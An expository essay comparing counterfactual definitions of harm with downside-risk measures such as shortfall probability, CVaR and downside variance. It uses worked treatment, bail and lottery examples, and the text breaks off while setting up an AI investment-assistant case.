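# Downside-risk and tail measures as proxies for harm in decision-making

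## Counterfactual harm and the three risk measures that could replace it

On the most widely accepted definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been under some default action, such as no treatment. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Computer scientists and statisticians have recently taken it up because algorithms now advise on drug doses and investments, and their developers want them to avoid doing harm. The definition is hard to apply because it depends on an outcome that did not happen. If a patient dies after an operation, nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without it.

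Investors have long managed risk without counterfactual comparisons. Since the 1950s, economists have used measures of downside risk that depend only on how often outcomes of each size occur: the probability of a bad outcome, the average of the worst outcomes, and the average squared shortfall below a target. Anyone with enough data can compute these. This raises the question of whether an agent, such as a doctor or a piece of software, can avoid harming people by controlling only quantities that an experiment can measure.

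### Potential outcomes and what a trial leaves open

Suppose a health service can offer a treatment or leave people alone, and the default action, written ā, is to leave them alone. Ana and Ben represent two equally common types of people whom no test can tell apart. Each person ends up with a health score, where higher is better. Ana would score 40 without treatment and 50 with it, while Ben would score 60 without treatment and 70 with it. These four scores are potential outcomes, where Y_a is the outcome an individual would have under action a. The individual effect, Y_a − Y_ā, is 10 for both Ana and Ben.

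Swapping the two outcomes under treatment would put Ana at 70 and Ben at 50. The treatment would then raise Ana's score by 30 and lower Ben's by 10. A randomised trial would look the same as before, with half of the untreated group scoring 40 and half 60, and half of the treated group scoring 50 and half 70. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) points out that a trial identifies the distribution of outcomes under each action but not their joint distribution. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) treats the data as a coarsened view of a population in which every person has two outcomes and the researcher sees only one.

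A coupling pairs each person's outcome under one action with their outcome under another, while keeping the distribution of outcomes under each action unchanged. The first story about Ana and Ben describes one coupling, which we can call parallel, and the second describes another, which we can call crossed. Blends of the two fit the trial as well as either one does. An interventional quantity depends only on the separate distributions, so it is the same under all of these couplings. The average score under treatment is an interventional quantity, but the number of people the treatment made worse off is not, because it depends on the coupling.

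To pick out a single coupling one needs a structural causal model, a set of equations and noise terms that fix every potential outcome together. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build their definitions on such models. Each observable variable follows by a fixed equation from its direct causes and a random noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. For the health service, let a be 1 for treatment and 0 for none, and let the noise e be 0 for Ana's type and 1 for Ben's. The two stories then become two models:

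- parallel: Y = 40 + 20e + 10a
- crossed: Y = 40 + 20e without treatment, and Y = 70 − 20e with it

Either model can be used to calculate what a person would have scored under the default action, by working back from the observed outcome to the noise, changing the action to the default, and running the equation forward again. If a treated person scores 50, then in the parallel model e must be 0, so the person would have scored 40 untreated and has gained 10. In the crossed model e must be 1, so the person would have scored 60 untreated and has lost 10.

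### Expected harm and the harm-penalised utility

Richens and colleagues turn the philosophers' definition into a number. Let U be the utility that the affected person attaches to an outcome (in the example, simply the score). Before anyone acts, the expected harm and expected benefit of action a are

E[h | a] = E[ max(0, U(Y_ā) − U(Y_a)) ]

E[b | a] = E[ max(0, U(Y_a) − U(Y_ā)) ]

Taking the maximum with zero stops one person's gain from cancelling another's loss. In the parallel model, the treatment has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 10. In the crossed model, half the people lose 10 and half gain 30, so the expected harm is 5 and the expected benefit is 15.

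A simpler quantity is the harm rate, P(Y_a < Y_ā), the share of individuals who do worse under the action than under the default. It is 0 in the parallel model and one half in the crossed one. The harm rate counts a loss of one point the same as a loss of fifty, whereas expected harm weights losses by their size. The two are equal when the only outcomes are survival and death, scored 1 and 0. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends both to sequential decisions, as the harm rate and harm value, and computes them separately for each group of people in the same observed state. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the same comparison with a baseline decision to an AI system's beliefs about the harm its decisions cause.

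One identity ties these definitions to ordinary decision theory:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

The gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. For each person, benefit minus harm is the difference between their two utilities. The average of these differences equals the difference between the average utilities, so it doesn't depend on how the utilities are paired. In the example, 10 − 0 and 15 − 5 both equal the rise in the average score from 50 to 60. A trial can therefore determine the difference between expected benefit and expected harm, but not either quantity on its own. An agent that maximises expected utility is also indifferent between the parallel and crossed treatments, since the extra 5 points of harm come with 5 extra points of benefit.

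To give harm more weight, Richens and colleagues subtract it a second time. An agent with harm aversion λ maximises the harm-penalised utility, whose expected value is

E[U | a] − λ E[h | a]

With λ above zero, the agent accepts one extra unit of harm only in return for 1 + λ extra units of benefit. In the crossed model, the treatment scores 60 − 5λ and the default scores 50, so an agent with λ above 2 leaves everyone untreated. In the parallel model, which produces identical data, the agent treats everyone, however harm-averse it is.

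Counterfactual harm depends on the default action, which Richens and colleagues treat as an input that the user must supply, much as a trial needs a control arm. If clinical guidelines require a treatment, giving it is the default, and a doctor who withholds it harms a patient whom it would have saved. For a passer-by with no duty of care, the default is to do nothing, so doing nothing does no harm, because the default can't be harmful relative to itself. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) fixes a default utility instead. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes their utility to end up below that level when another action would have led to something better. A shortfall measure gives the probability of an outcome below a fixed level, but leaves out whether the action caused that outcome and whether another action would have led to a better one.

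### The case for a substitute

The example of Ana and Ben shows the main reason to want a replacement for counterfactual harm. Two structural models can predict the same results for every experiment but give different values for harm, and more data can't show which is right. Richens and colleagues prove that such models exist for a broad class of decisions. Computing expected harm therefore requires an assumption about the coupling from another source, perhaps biology, and Sawant and Stensrud describe these assumptions as strong and in principle untestable.

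One way to proceed is to assume that a person's two potential outcomes are independent. Richens and colleagues note that this assumption is needed to get from harm to the risk rates that clinical trials report. For Ana and Ben's population it gives an expected harm of 2.5, halfway between the two models, but nothing in the trial supports that figure over 0 or 5. A more cautious approach, which they also propose, is to penalise the largest harm that the data allow. When outcomes are simply good or bad, the share of people harmed can be no larger than the smaller of two observable shares: those who do well under the default and those who do badly under the action. An agent that uses such a bound will never exceed its chosen ratio of harm to benefit, but it may refuse good treatments. With the bound of 5 and a λ of 3, it would refuse the treatment even if the parallel model were true and everyone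 stood to gain.

Some statisticians doubt that the unobservable part deserves any weight. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, contrast the counterfactual approach with an interventionist one, which relies on experimental observations alone. On the interventionist definition, an action is harmful if average utility under it is lower than under the default, so the treatment is harmless in both of the models above. Their most serious objection is that an agent that departs from the policy minimising expected deaths in order to avoid counterfactual harm will in general let more people die. The objection has force, though a defender of harm aversion can reply that the agent knowingly accepts these extra deaths to avoid killing people who would otherwise have lived. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and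 Stensrud argue that the two approaches always reach the same decisions in settings they call uncontroversial. If so, dropping counterfactuals could change decisions only in controversial settings.

However, average utility is a crude guide to harm, because large gains for some people can offset ruin for others. The measures below also require only the separate outcome distributions, but they focus on bad outcomes.

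### Three measures of downside risk

Take a lottery that pays 100 with probability 0.90, 20 with probability 0.08 and −50 with probability 0.02. Its mean is 90.6.

The shortfall probability, P(Y < t), is the chance that the outcome falls below a chosen threshold t. With t = 50 it is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. The idea goes back to A. D. Roy's 1952 safety-first principle, under which an investor minimises the probability of disaster (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012, *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*). According to *The Risks and Rewards of Minimizing Shortfall Probability*, Roy made the criterion workable with Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the mean and variance. It caps the probability at the variance divided by the squared distance from the mean to the threshold. The cap can be very loose. For the lottery it is 0.53, more than five times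 the true probability.

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 10% the worst cases are the two lower prizes, and the average is (0.08 × 20 − 0.02 × 50) / 0.10 = 6. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a manuscript that became a journal article in 2000, made it a practical tool. The quantity already had other names, among them mean excess loss and tail VaR. What they contributed was a way to compute and optimise it without first locating the boundary of the tail. They worked with losses; in terms of outcomes, where higher is better, their formula reads

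CVaR_α(Y) = max over c of { c − E[ max(0, c − Y) ] / α }

Setting c = 50 for the lottery gives 50 − 4.4 / 0.10 = 6 again. The 1999 manuscript assumes distributions without jumps, but the distribution of a three-prize lottery jumps at each prize. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to such cases. At α = 5%, for instance, the tail includes all of the probability of the −50 prize and only part of the probability of the 20 prize, and CVaR drops to −8. For an agent that makes many decisions in a row, we must also specify whether the worst fraction refers to single steps or whole sequences.

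Downside variance is the average squared shortfall below a target t, with outcomes above the target counting as zero: E[ max(0, t − Y)² ]. With a target of 50, the lottery's downside variance is 0.08 × 30² + 0.02 × 100² = 272. Harry Markowitz's 1952 portfolio theory measured risk by ordinary variance. He suggested a downside version in 1959 but stayed with variance, partly because the downside version took two to four times as much computing time. In 1977 Peter Fishburn generalised downside variance to a family of measures for outcomes below a fixed target. These measures can raise the shortfall to the power 1, 2 or 3 before averaging, and higher powers give more weight to the largest shortfalls. *Downside Risk Portfolios*, part of an online textbook, compares portfolios built with each of the three powers.

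The measures respond to different features of a distribution. The table changes one prize of the lottery at a time.

| Lottery | Mean | Variance | Shortfall probability (below 50) | CVaR (worst 10%) | Downside variance (target 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 90.6 | 874 | 0.10 | 6 | 272 |
| Worst prize −500 instead of −50 | 81.6 | 7,373 | 0.10 | −84 | 6,122 |
| Best prize 200 instead of 100 | 180.6 | 3,466 | 0.10 | 6 | 272 |

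The shortfall probability stays the same when a loss becomes ten times deeper, which is a serious weakness in a proxy for harm. Variance, by contrast, quadruples when the best prize doubles, so an agent that penalises variance may turn down a pure improvement. The choice of measure matters more when outcomes are lopsided, with a few people doing very badly, than when they follow a normal distribution. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that if returns are normal and the investor's minimum average return is binding, minimising CVaR picks the same portfolio as minimising variance.

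### Penalties, constraints and added risk

A decision-maker can use any of these measures as a penalty, choosing the action with the highest E[U | a] − λR(a), where R is the risk. A large enough gain can then outweigh any amount of risk. Alternatively, the decision-maker can cap the risk and maximise expected utility among the actions that stay under the cap. This rules out any action over the cap, no matter how much good it does. Investors often do the reverse and minimise risk subject to a minimum expected return. In their worked example, Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise the risk of a portfolio that must return at least 1.1% a month on average.

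Both forms use absolute risk, which depends only on the action itself, whereas harm is relative to a default. The closer analogue of harm is therefore added risk, which is an action's risk measure minus that of the default action. Added risk can also be used in a penalty or a constraint. Since a high CVaR is good, its sign must be reversed to make it a measure of risk. Added risk is one-sided if only increases count, so that an agent gets no credit for making things safer than the default.

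The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose the default in the lottery example is itself risky, paying 100 with probability 0.85 and 0 with probability 0.15. Its shortfall probability is 0.15, its CVaR is 0 and its downside variance is 375. The lottery is safer by all three measures, so its one-sided penalty on added risk is zero. Suppose also that a third option pays everyone 70 for certain. An agent with an absolute penalty on downside variance prefers this option to both others once λ passes about 0.076. But 85% of people would have had 100 under the default, and each of them loses 30 under the certain option, which is an expected harm of 25.5 on any coupling. The agent with the one-sided penalty chooses the lottery.

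The lottery still has an expected harm of between 1 and 9.4 relative to the default, depending on the coupling. The minimum of 1 occurs when everyone who draws −50 would have had 0 under the default. No coupling gives a lower figure, because the default outcome is never below 0. None of the three added-risk measures shows this loss at the settings used so far, but a finer setting does, since CVaR over the worst 1% of cases is 0 under the default and −50 under the lottery.

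No choice of threshold, target or tail fraction lets these measures detect the harm Ben may have suffered. The treated scores of 50 and 70 are the untreated scores of 40 and 60 raised by ten, so the treatment's added risk is always zero or negative. Yet in the crossed model, the treatment leaves half the population 10 points worse off.

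## Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues motivate their definition of harm with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so its survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, so its survival rate is also 0.8. Richens and colleagues say that doctors nevertheless systematically favour treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it. The two treatments produce the same survival data but do different amounts of harm, whereas in the example of Ana and Ben one set of data fitted two accounts of a single treatment.

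### Three hidden factors

To calculate the harm, Richens and colleagues give each patient three independent traits that doctors can't see. Half of the patients are robust, which means that they would recover without treatment. Some 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. If 1 stands for survival and 0 for death, the potential outcomes are:

- no treatment: Y_ā = 1 if the patient is robust, and 0 otherwise
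- treatment 1: Y_1 = 1 if the patient is robust or not resistant, and 0 otherwise
- treatment 2: Y_2 = 1 if the patient is not allergic, and 0 otherwise

Under treatment 1, patients who are resistant and not robust die, a share of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. All of them would have died untreated, so the harm rate is 0. Under treatment 2, the allergic 20% die. Half of them are robust and would have lived untreated, so the harm rate is 0.1. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients.

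| | Survive either way | Survive only if treated | Die only if treated | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 500 | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| Treatment 2 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |

Compared with treatment 1, treatment 2 saves 100 more people from the disease and kills 100 people who would have survived it. Expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. Both equal 0.3, the rise in survival from 0.5 to 0.8. The harm-penalised utility is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so any harm-averse agent prefers treatment 1. If only treatment 2 is available, the agent uses it when λ is below 3 and leaves everyone untreated when λ is above 3.

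Equal survival rates make the choice look easier than it usually is. If only 19% of patients were allergic, treatment 2 would save 81% of patients and have a harm rate of 0.095. An agent with λ above about 0.11 would still choose treatment 1, and 10 more patients in every 1,000 would die. Sarvet and Stensrud object to this kind of trade.

### Identical risk on every measure

All three risk measures have the same value for both treatments. The threshold for the shortfall probability lies between death and survival, and the target for downside variance is survival.

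| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall probability | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CVaR (worst 10%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR (worst 50%) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Downside variance | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under every option, the worst 10% of cases are all deaths, so CVaR is 0. Under either treatment, the worst 50% of cases consist of the 20% who die and another 30% who live, so the average is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

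Measuring added risk doesn't distinguish the two treatments, because it subtracts the same number from both. The added shortfall probability and the added downside variance are both −0.3 for each treatment. Both treatments are safer than no treatment, so a one-sided penalty is zero for each. Other thresholds, targets and tail fractions give different numbers, but the treatments still tie because they have the same distribution of outcomes.

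CVaR would distinguish the two treatments if we applied it to the individual effect, Y_a − Y_ā, instead of the outcome. The worst 10% of effects average 0 under treatment 1 and −1 under treatment 2. But *What's the Harm?* shows that for binary outcomes, this CVaR depends only on the harm rate and the average effect. A trial gives the average effect, so if it also gave this CVaR at every tail fraction, we could work out the harm rate, which trial data generally can't identify.

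### Bounds on the harm rate

A trial does put limits on the harm rate, however. Let q be the share of patients who would survive untreated but die if treated. A trial of either drug finds that 50% survive untreated and 80% survive treated, which fixes the size of the other three groups:

- survive either way: 0.5 − q
- survive only if treated: 0.3 + q
- die either way: 0.2 − q

No group can have a negative size, so q must lie between 0 and 0.2, and every value in that range is possible. The model of treatment 1 has q = 0 and the model of treatment 2 has q = 0.1, but the trial results fit either value for either drug. Treatment 2 would have a harm rate of 0.2 if all the allergic patients were robust, and 0 if none were.

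The same argument works for any pair of survival rates. As before, the harm rate can't exceed the share who die under the action or the share who survive under the default. At the other end, some people who die under the action would have died anyway, but there can be no more of them than there are deaths under the default. Any further deaths must be harm. Together these give

max(0, P(Y_a = 0) − P(Y_ā = 0)) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(P(Y_a = 0), P(Y_ā = 1))

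*What's the Harm?* proves that these bounds are the tightest possible given only the two survival rates. The bounds correspond to the two extreme couplings, one that pairs good outcomes with good outcomes as often as possible and one that pairs good outcomes with bad outcomes as often as possible. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) reaches the same result for binary outcomes and notes that these couplings generally don't give the tightest bounds for graded outcomes.

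Two of the quantities in the formula are risk measures. With a threshold between death and survival, P(Y_a = 0) is the action's shortfall probability. A cap on shortfall probability therefore caps the harm rate, whatever the coupling. If a hospital permits only treatments with a death rate of at most 5%, then at most 5% of the patients given any permitted treatment are killed by it when they would have lived without it. But this cap would rule out both drugs in the example, even though each saves a net 300 people in 1,000. Leaving patients untreated would also exceed the cap, so the hospital would have no permitted option.

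The added shortfall probability, P(Y_a = 0) − P(Y_ā = 0), is only a lower bound on the rate of harm. If it is positive, the action must harm somebody, but a zero or negative value doesn't rule out harm. A drug with a 50% survival rate would have an added shortfall of zero here, yet its harm rate could be as high as 0.5. At 0.5, it would kill every patient who would otherwise have lived and save every patient who would otherwise have died.

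Assumptions about the coupling can narrow the range. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) describes a family of assumptions that set a minimum for the odds ratio between a person's two potential outcomes. A minimum of 0 allows every coupling. A minimum of 1 requires non-negative correlation, which means that people who would do well under one action are at least as likely as others to do well under the other. For the two drugs, this cuts the highest possible harm rate from 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An infinite odds ratio leaves only the coupling with no harm. Non-negative correlation is plausible when general health drives both outcomes, and much less so when the drug kills through a mechanism unrelated to the disease.

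Using information about patients to narrow down the harm rate is safer than relying on assumptions. Suppose a blood test splits the patients into two equal groups. Without treatment, 90% of the first group and 10% of the second survive. With treatment, 80% of each group survive. The overall survival rates are still 50% without treatment and 80% with it. But treatment lowers survival in the first group, so the harm rate in that group is between 0.1 and 0.2. In the second group it is between 0 and 0.1. Averaging the two puts the overall harm rate between 0.05 and 0.15. Doctors can also use the test to make treatment safer, by not treating the first group.

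*What's the Harm?* proves that the range narrows to a single number only if, among patients with the same observed characteristics, everyone has the same outcome under at least one of the two actions. A reliable allergy test would meet this condition for treatment 2, because allergic patients always die under it and others always live. The harm rate is then the share of patients who are allergic times their survival rate without treatment, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The same test would also let doctors prevent this harm by not giving the drug to allergic patients.

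### Harmful choices after a shift in outcomes

Richens and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond this example. They define a factual objective as the expected value of any fixed function J(a, x, y) of the action, the person's known characteristics and the outcome. Examples include expected utility and the score from a reward model trained on human feedback to rate actions and their outcomes.

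To judge objectives without choosing a value of λ, they call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful whenever treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful if some policy that maximises it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action.

They prove in Theorem 2 that maximising the harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful, in any environment, for any λ above zero. The proof is that if another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, it would have a higher harm-penalised utility, so the agent would have chosen it.

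Theorems 3 and 4 concern shifts in the outcome distribution, such as a drug behaving differently in a new population. Both require the actions' outcomes to overlap, meaning that the best outcome under each action is better than the worst outcome under any other. This excludes a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated. By Theorem 3, if the outcomes overlap, then for any utility function there is a shift after which maximising expected utility is strictly harmful. The shift makes the treatment and the default equally good on average, but the treatment helps some people and hurts others. The default does no harm relative to itself, so treating people is strictly harmful, yet an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two.

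Theorem 3 is weaker than it sounds. If an action maximises expected utility, another action can match that utility but not exceed it. An agent that maximises the patient's utility can therefore take a strictly harmful action only in an exact tie, which is rare in practice.

Theorem 4 covers every factual objective, including those that depart from the patient's utility, and assumes a default action and two others. The two drugs illustrate the proof. The model above is world A. In world B the drugs swap roles: treatment 1 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it, while treatment 2 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. In both worlds 50% of untreated patients survive, and 80% survive under each drug, so a factual objective gives each action the same value in both worlds. An objective that ranks treatment 1 higher is therefore strictly harmful in world B, one that ranks treatment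 2 higher is strictly harmful in world A, and one that ranks them equally permits the harmful drug in both.

Suppose a designer knows about the allergy to treatment 2 and adds an extra penalty for deaths under that drug. The agent then chooses correctly in world A, but in world B the same penalty makes it give every patient the harmful drug. Retraining the agent in world B doesn't change this, because the data are the same in both worlds.

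The general proof follows this pattern, starting from a model in which all three actions have the same expected utility and each person's potential outcomes are independent of one another. If the two non-default actions differ in harm, the proof mixes the more harmful one at random with the default until the two are equally harmful. It then re-pairs the outcomes of one non-default action with those of the default, which raises or lowers that action's harm without changing the distribution of outcomes for any action.

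Neither CVaR nor a one-sided penalty on added risk is a factual objective in this sense. When we mix two distributions, the expected value of a fixed function is the weighted average of its expected values under each, but CVaR doesn't have this property. Over the worst 10% of outcomes, CVaR is 1 for certain survival and 0 for certain death, but it is 0 rather than 0.5 for an even chance of each. One might therefore hope that the theorem doesn't apply to CVaR.

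The proof doesn't use the averaging property. It relies only on the objective having the same value before and after the re-pairing, which is true of any function of the separate outcome distributions. The argument therefore extends to shortfall probability, CVaR and downside variance, to penalties and caps based on them, and to added risk. It also holds for the diluted action, because its outcome distribution stays the same.

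As stated, however, Theorem 4 has an exception. An objective that gives 1 for the default action and 0 for anything else is factual, and an agent that follows it always takes the default. Since the default has no expected harm in any model, this objective is never strictly harmful. The proof covers agents choosing between options other than the default. An agent can thus avoid strict harm without using counterfactuals by never acting, but half the patients then die.

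The theorem proves that a harmful shift exists for each objective, but it does not establish how often such shifts occur or how much harm they do. A risk measure could do well in every population a hospital is likely to treat and still fail in one constructed for a proof.

The larger gap is that Theorem 2 assumes the agent knows the structural causal model of its environment. Worlds A and B produce the same data, so an agent that maximises the harm-penalised utility makes the right choice only if someone tells it which world it is in. If it applies the model of world A in world B, it gives every patient the harmful drug. The theorems compare an agent that knows the coupling with agents that don't, and much of the harm-penalised utility's advantage comes from that knowledge.

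Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents are unlikely to know the true model in complex domains. They point to simulations, where a programmer can rerun the same random events under another action, and to deep learning methods that learn approximate counterfactuals. Penalising the upper bound on harm instead doesn't help, because the bound is a function of the separate outcome distributions, so the extended argument applies to it too. The bound is 0.2 for both drugs, so an agent that penalises it is indifferent between them in both worlds A and B. With λ above 1.5, the agent would leave everyone untreated.

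### Counterfactual losses that data can settle

Some objectives refer to what would have happened under a different decision but still depend only on observable quantities. Koch and Imai (2026) work out exactly which ones in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. They score each decision d by a loss (lower is better) that may depend on the person's outcomes under every available decision. They assume that, among people with the same known characteristics, treatment choice in the data is independent of the potential outcomes and each treatment has some chance of occurring. A randomised trial satisfies both conditions.

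A loss is additive if it has the form

ℓ(d; y_0, y_1, …) = g(y_0, y_1, …) + w_0(d, y_0) + w_1(d, y_1) + …

Each w term involves the decision and one potential outcome. The g term can combine the potential outcomes in any way but can't depend on the decision. Koch and Imai prove that data can identify the difference in expected loss between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive. The g term may remain unknown, but it is the same for every policy, so it drops out of the comparison. Data can identify the expected loss itself only if the loss can be written without a g term.

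Harm fails this condition. Let decision 0 be the default and decision 1 the treatment. For binary outcomes, the harm from treating someone is Y_ā(1 − Y_a), which is 1 if the person would have lived untreated but dies when treated. Multiplying out gives Y_ā − Y_ā·Y_a, where the product Y_ā·Y_a depends on both outcomes. This product can't go into the g term, because the harm arises only if the doctor treats.

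Koch and Imai also give a test for additivity that requires no data. It uses the loss from treating minus the loss from not treating, calculated for each of the four types of patient. The loss is additive exactly when the differences for the types who always survive and never survive have the same sum as those for the types whom treatment saves and kills. For the harm term, the first sum is 0 + 0 = 0 and the second is 0 + 1 = 1, so the term is not additive. For the harm-penalised utility with its sign reversed, the sums are 0 and λ, which are equal only if λ is zero, meaning the agent has no harm aversion.

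In one population, half the people survive with or without treatment and the other half die either way. In a second population, treatment saves half the people and kills the other half. A trial in either population would find 50% survival in both arms. Any loss whose expected value can be determined from trial data must therefore lead to the same recommendation in both populations, but a harm-averse doctor would object to the treatment only in the second.

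Earlier work by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, which Koch and Imai discuss, proposes a loss in the spirit of "do no harm", under which killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. That loss is additive only if the two mistakes count equally, so the asymmetry that expresses the doctor's oath prevents identification. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), a companion paper with Tomasz Strzalecki, shows that preferences over realised and counterfactual outcomes together can satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so the asymmetry doesn't make the preference irrational.

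Koch and Imai prove that when there are only two actions, every additive loss has an ordinary loss that ranks policies in the same way. Suppose a doctor's loss falls by 1 point if the patient survives and rises by r points if the patient would have survived under the option not taken. The loss is −Y_d + r·Y_{1−d}, where 1 − d is the other option, which equals −(1 + r)·Y_d + r·(Y_0 + Y_1). The second term is the same for both decisions, so the doctor's regret only puts more weight on survival. For a choice between treating and not treating, an objective therefore either reduces to one that depends only on realised outcomes or requires information that data can't supply.

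Koch and Imai use the example of a judge who can release a defendant, release them under supervision, or detain them. A good outcome is no new crime before trial, which detention guarantees. The judge may regret a harsh decision if a more lenient one would also have prevented crime. This regret is additive because each part of it depends on the decision and on one potential outcome. But with these three actions, no ordinary loss gives the same rankings in every population, because the regret about supervision or release depends on which harsher option the judge chose.

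Their numerical example assigns a loss of 1 to a crime, 0.03 to supervision and 0.3 to detention. 40% of people would commit no crime if released, and 45% would commit none if supervised. Without regret, the expected losses are 0.60 for release, 0.58 for supervision and 0.30 for detention, so the judge detains everyone. With regret, detaining someone adds a loss of r for each lenient option, release or supervision, under which that person would have committed no crime. Supervising someone who would have committed no crime if released adds 0.1r. The expected loss from detention rises to 0.30 + 0.85r and that from supervision to 0.58 + 0.04r. The judge switches to supervision when r passes about 0.35, and to release when it passes 0.5. The calculation's only information about how people would behave is the two shares, 40% and 45%.

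The judge can't treat harm to the public in the same way. A penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime but wouldn't have under supervision involves the product of two potential outcomes, so it fails for the same reason as a penalty for the harm from treatment 2. An additive loss can penalize a doctor for treating patients who would have recovered anyway, but that penalty would be the same for both drugs.

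The last possibility is to restrict the population. Koch and Imai show that every counterfactual loss becomes additive if outcomes are binary and we can order the actions so that nobody does worse under a later action than an earlier one. For a treatment and a default, this monotonicity means that the treatment either never harms anyone or never helps anyone. The harm rate is zero in the first case and equals the added shortfall probability in the second. Under either assumption, a one-sided penalty on added shortfall probability is therefore the same as a penalty on the harm rate.

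Treatment 1 satisfies monotonicity and treatment 2 doesn't. Survival rises with both drugs, so the trial shows that each helps some patients. It can't confirm that either drug never harms anyone, so assuming monotonicity for a treatment that improves survival means assuming the answer to whether it harms anyone.

### Harm relative to a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, analyse the same two drugs and find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. Their earlier *A Causal Analysis of Harm* asked only whether an action harms someone. The later paper measures how much, using a default utility d as a threshold. If an action causes an outcome with utility u when an alternative would have led to utility u′, the harm is

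max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

When there are several alternatives, the largest value counts. An outcome at or above d is never harmful, and raising u′ above d doesn't increase the harm. For the two drugs, Beckers and colleagues set d at the utility of a cure, so every death falls below it.

They find harm in treatment 1 because they compare it with treatment 2 as well as with no treatment. Treatment 1 fails 20% of patients. If the effects of the two drugs are independent, treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those patients, so treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all patients. The other 4% would have died under every option. The 16% figure depends on independence. If the same patients die under both drugs, treatment 1 harms nobody, and if no patient dies under both, it harms 20%. The trial results are consistent with both cases, so the harm rate still depends on the unknown coupling under the changed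 definition.

The two accounts differ on treatment 2 because they define a cause differently. Richens and colleagues ask whether the patient would have lived without the drug, so they leave out the allergic patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. Beckers and colleagues allow some facts to be held fixed when imagining the case without the drug. One such fact is that the disease did not kill these patients, because the drug killed them first. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the drug, the patients live, so on their account the drug caused all of the deaths.

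*A Causal Analysis of Harm* defends this approach with a story in which Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. Most people would say that the heart attack harmed him, even though he would have died without it. Richens and colleagues respond with a case in which a soldier is drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if an officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as harm even though the soldier would have died either way. Richens and colleagues instead handle cases like the heart attack by tracing harm along selected causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this method gives no rule for selecting the paths.

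The definition of harm that uses a default utility is closer to a shortfall measure than the definition that uses a default action. Harm occurs only when utility falls below the default utility d, so the share of people harmed is never greater than the probability of a shortfall below d. For treatment 2, both are 0.2. Expected harm is also never greater than the average shortfall below d. Under this definition, shortfall measures with the threshold set at d can therefore serve as upper limits on harm.

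The choice of d can reverse a decision, as the choice of a threshold would. Beckers and colleagues imagine a patient whose medication keeps them stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery would restore them to a utility of 1, but it carries a small probability p of death, which has a utility of 0. If d is 1, staying on the medication does more harm than the surgery. If the patient has grown used to their condition and d is 0.5, the medication does no harm and the surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p.

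Beckers and colleagues also object to using no treatment as the default, because under that default a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They argue that this makes no treatment preferable to treatment 2, contrary to medical practice. The objection succeeds against an agent that only minimises harm, but the harm-penalised utility also counts benefits. In this example, it ranks no treatment above treatment 2 only when λ is above 3.

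In their reply, Richens and colleagues say that comparing each drug with the best option for each patient holds doctors to a standard that medicine doesn't normally use. Trials measure a drug's harm against a placebo or control group. A drug that works less well than another for some patients is less beneficial to them, but it wouldn't ordinarily be called harmful unless those patients did worse on it than with no treatment. On this view, the 16% of patients who die under treatment 1 and would have lived under treatment 2 miss a benefit, but treatment 1 does not harm them.

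## An investment assistant choosing between a free gain and a safe exit

The two drugs were hard to tell apart because nobody can observe how a patient's outcomes pair up. Richens and colleagues also describe a case in which the pairing is clear, because every option is a bet on the same market. Alice invests $80 in shares and expects a normally distributed return, Y, with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and it finds three options:

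- scale the investment by a factor K between 0 and 20, so that Alice receives KY
- make a clever trade that Alice didn't know about, so that she receives Y + 10
- cancel the investment and return $80

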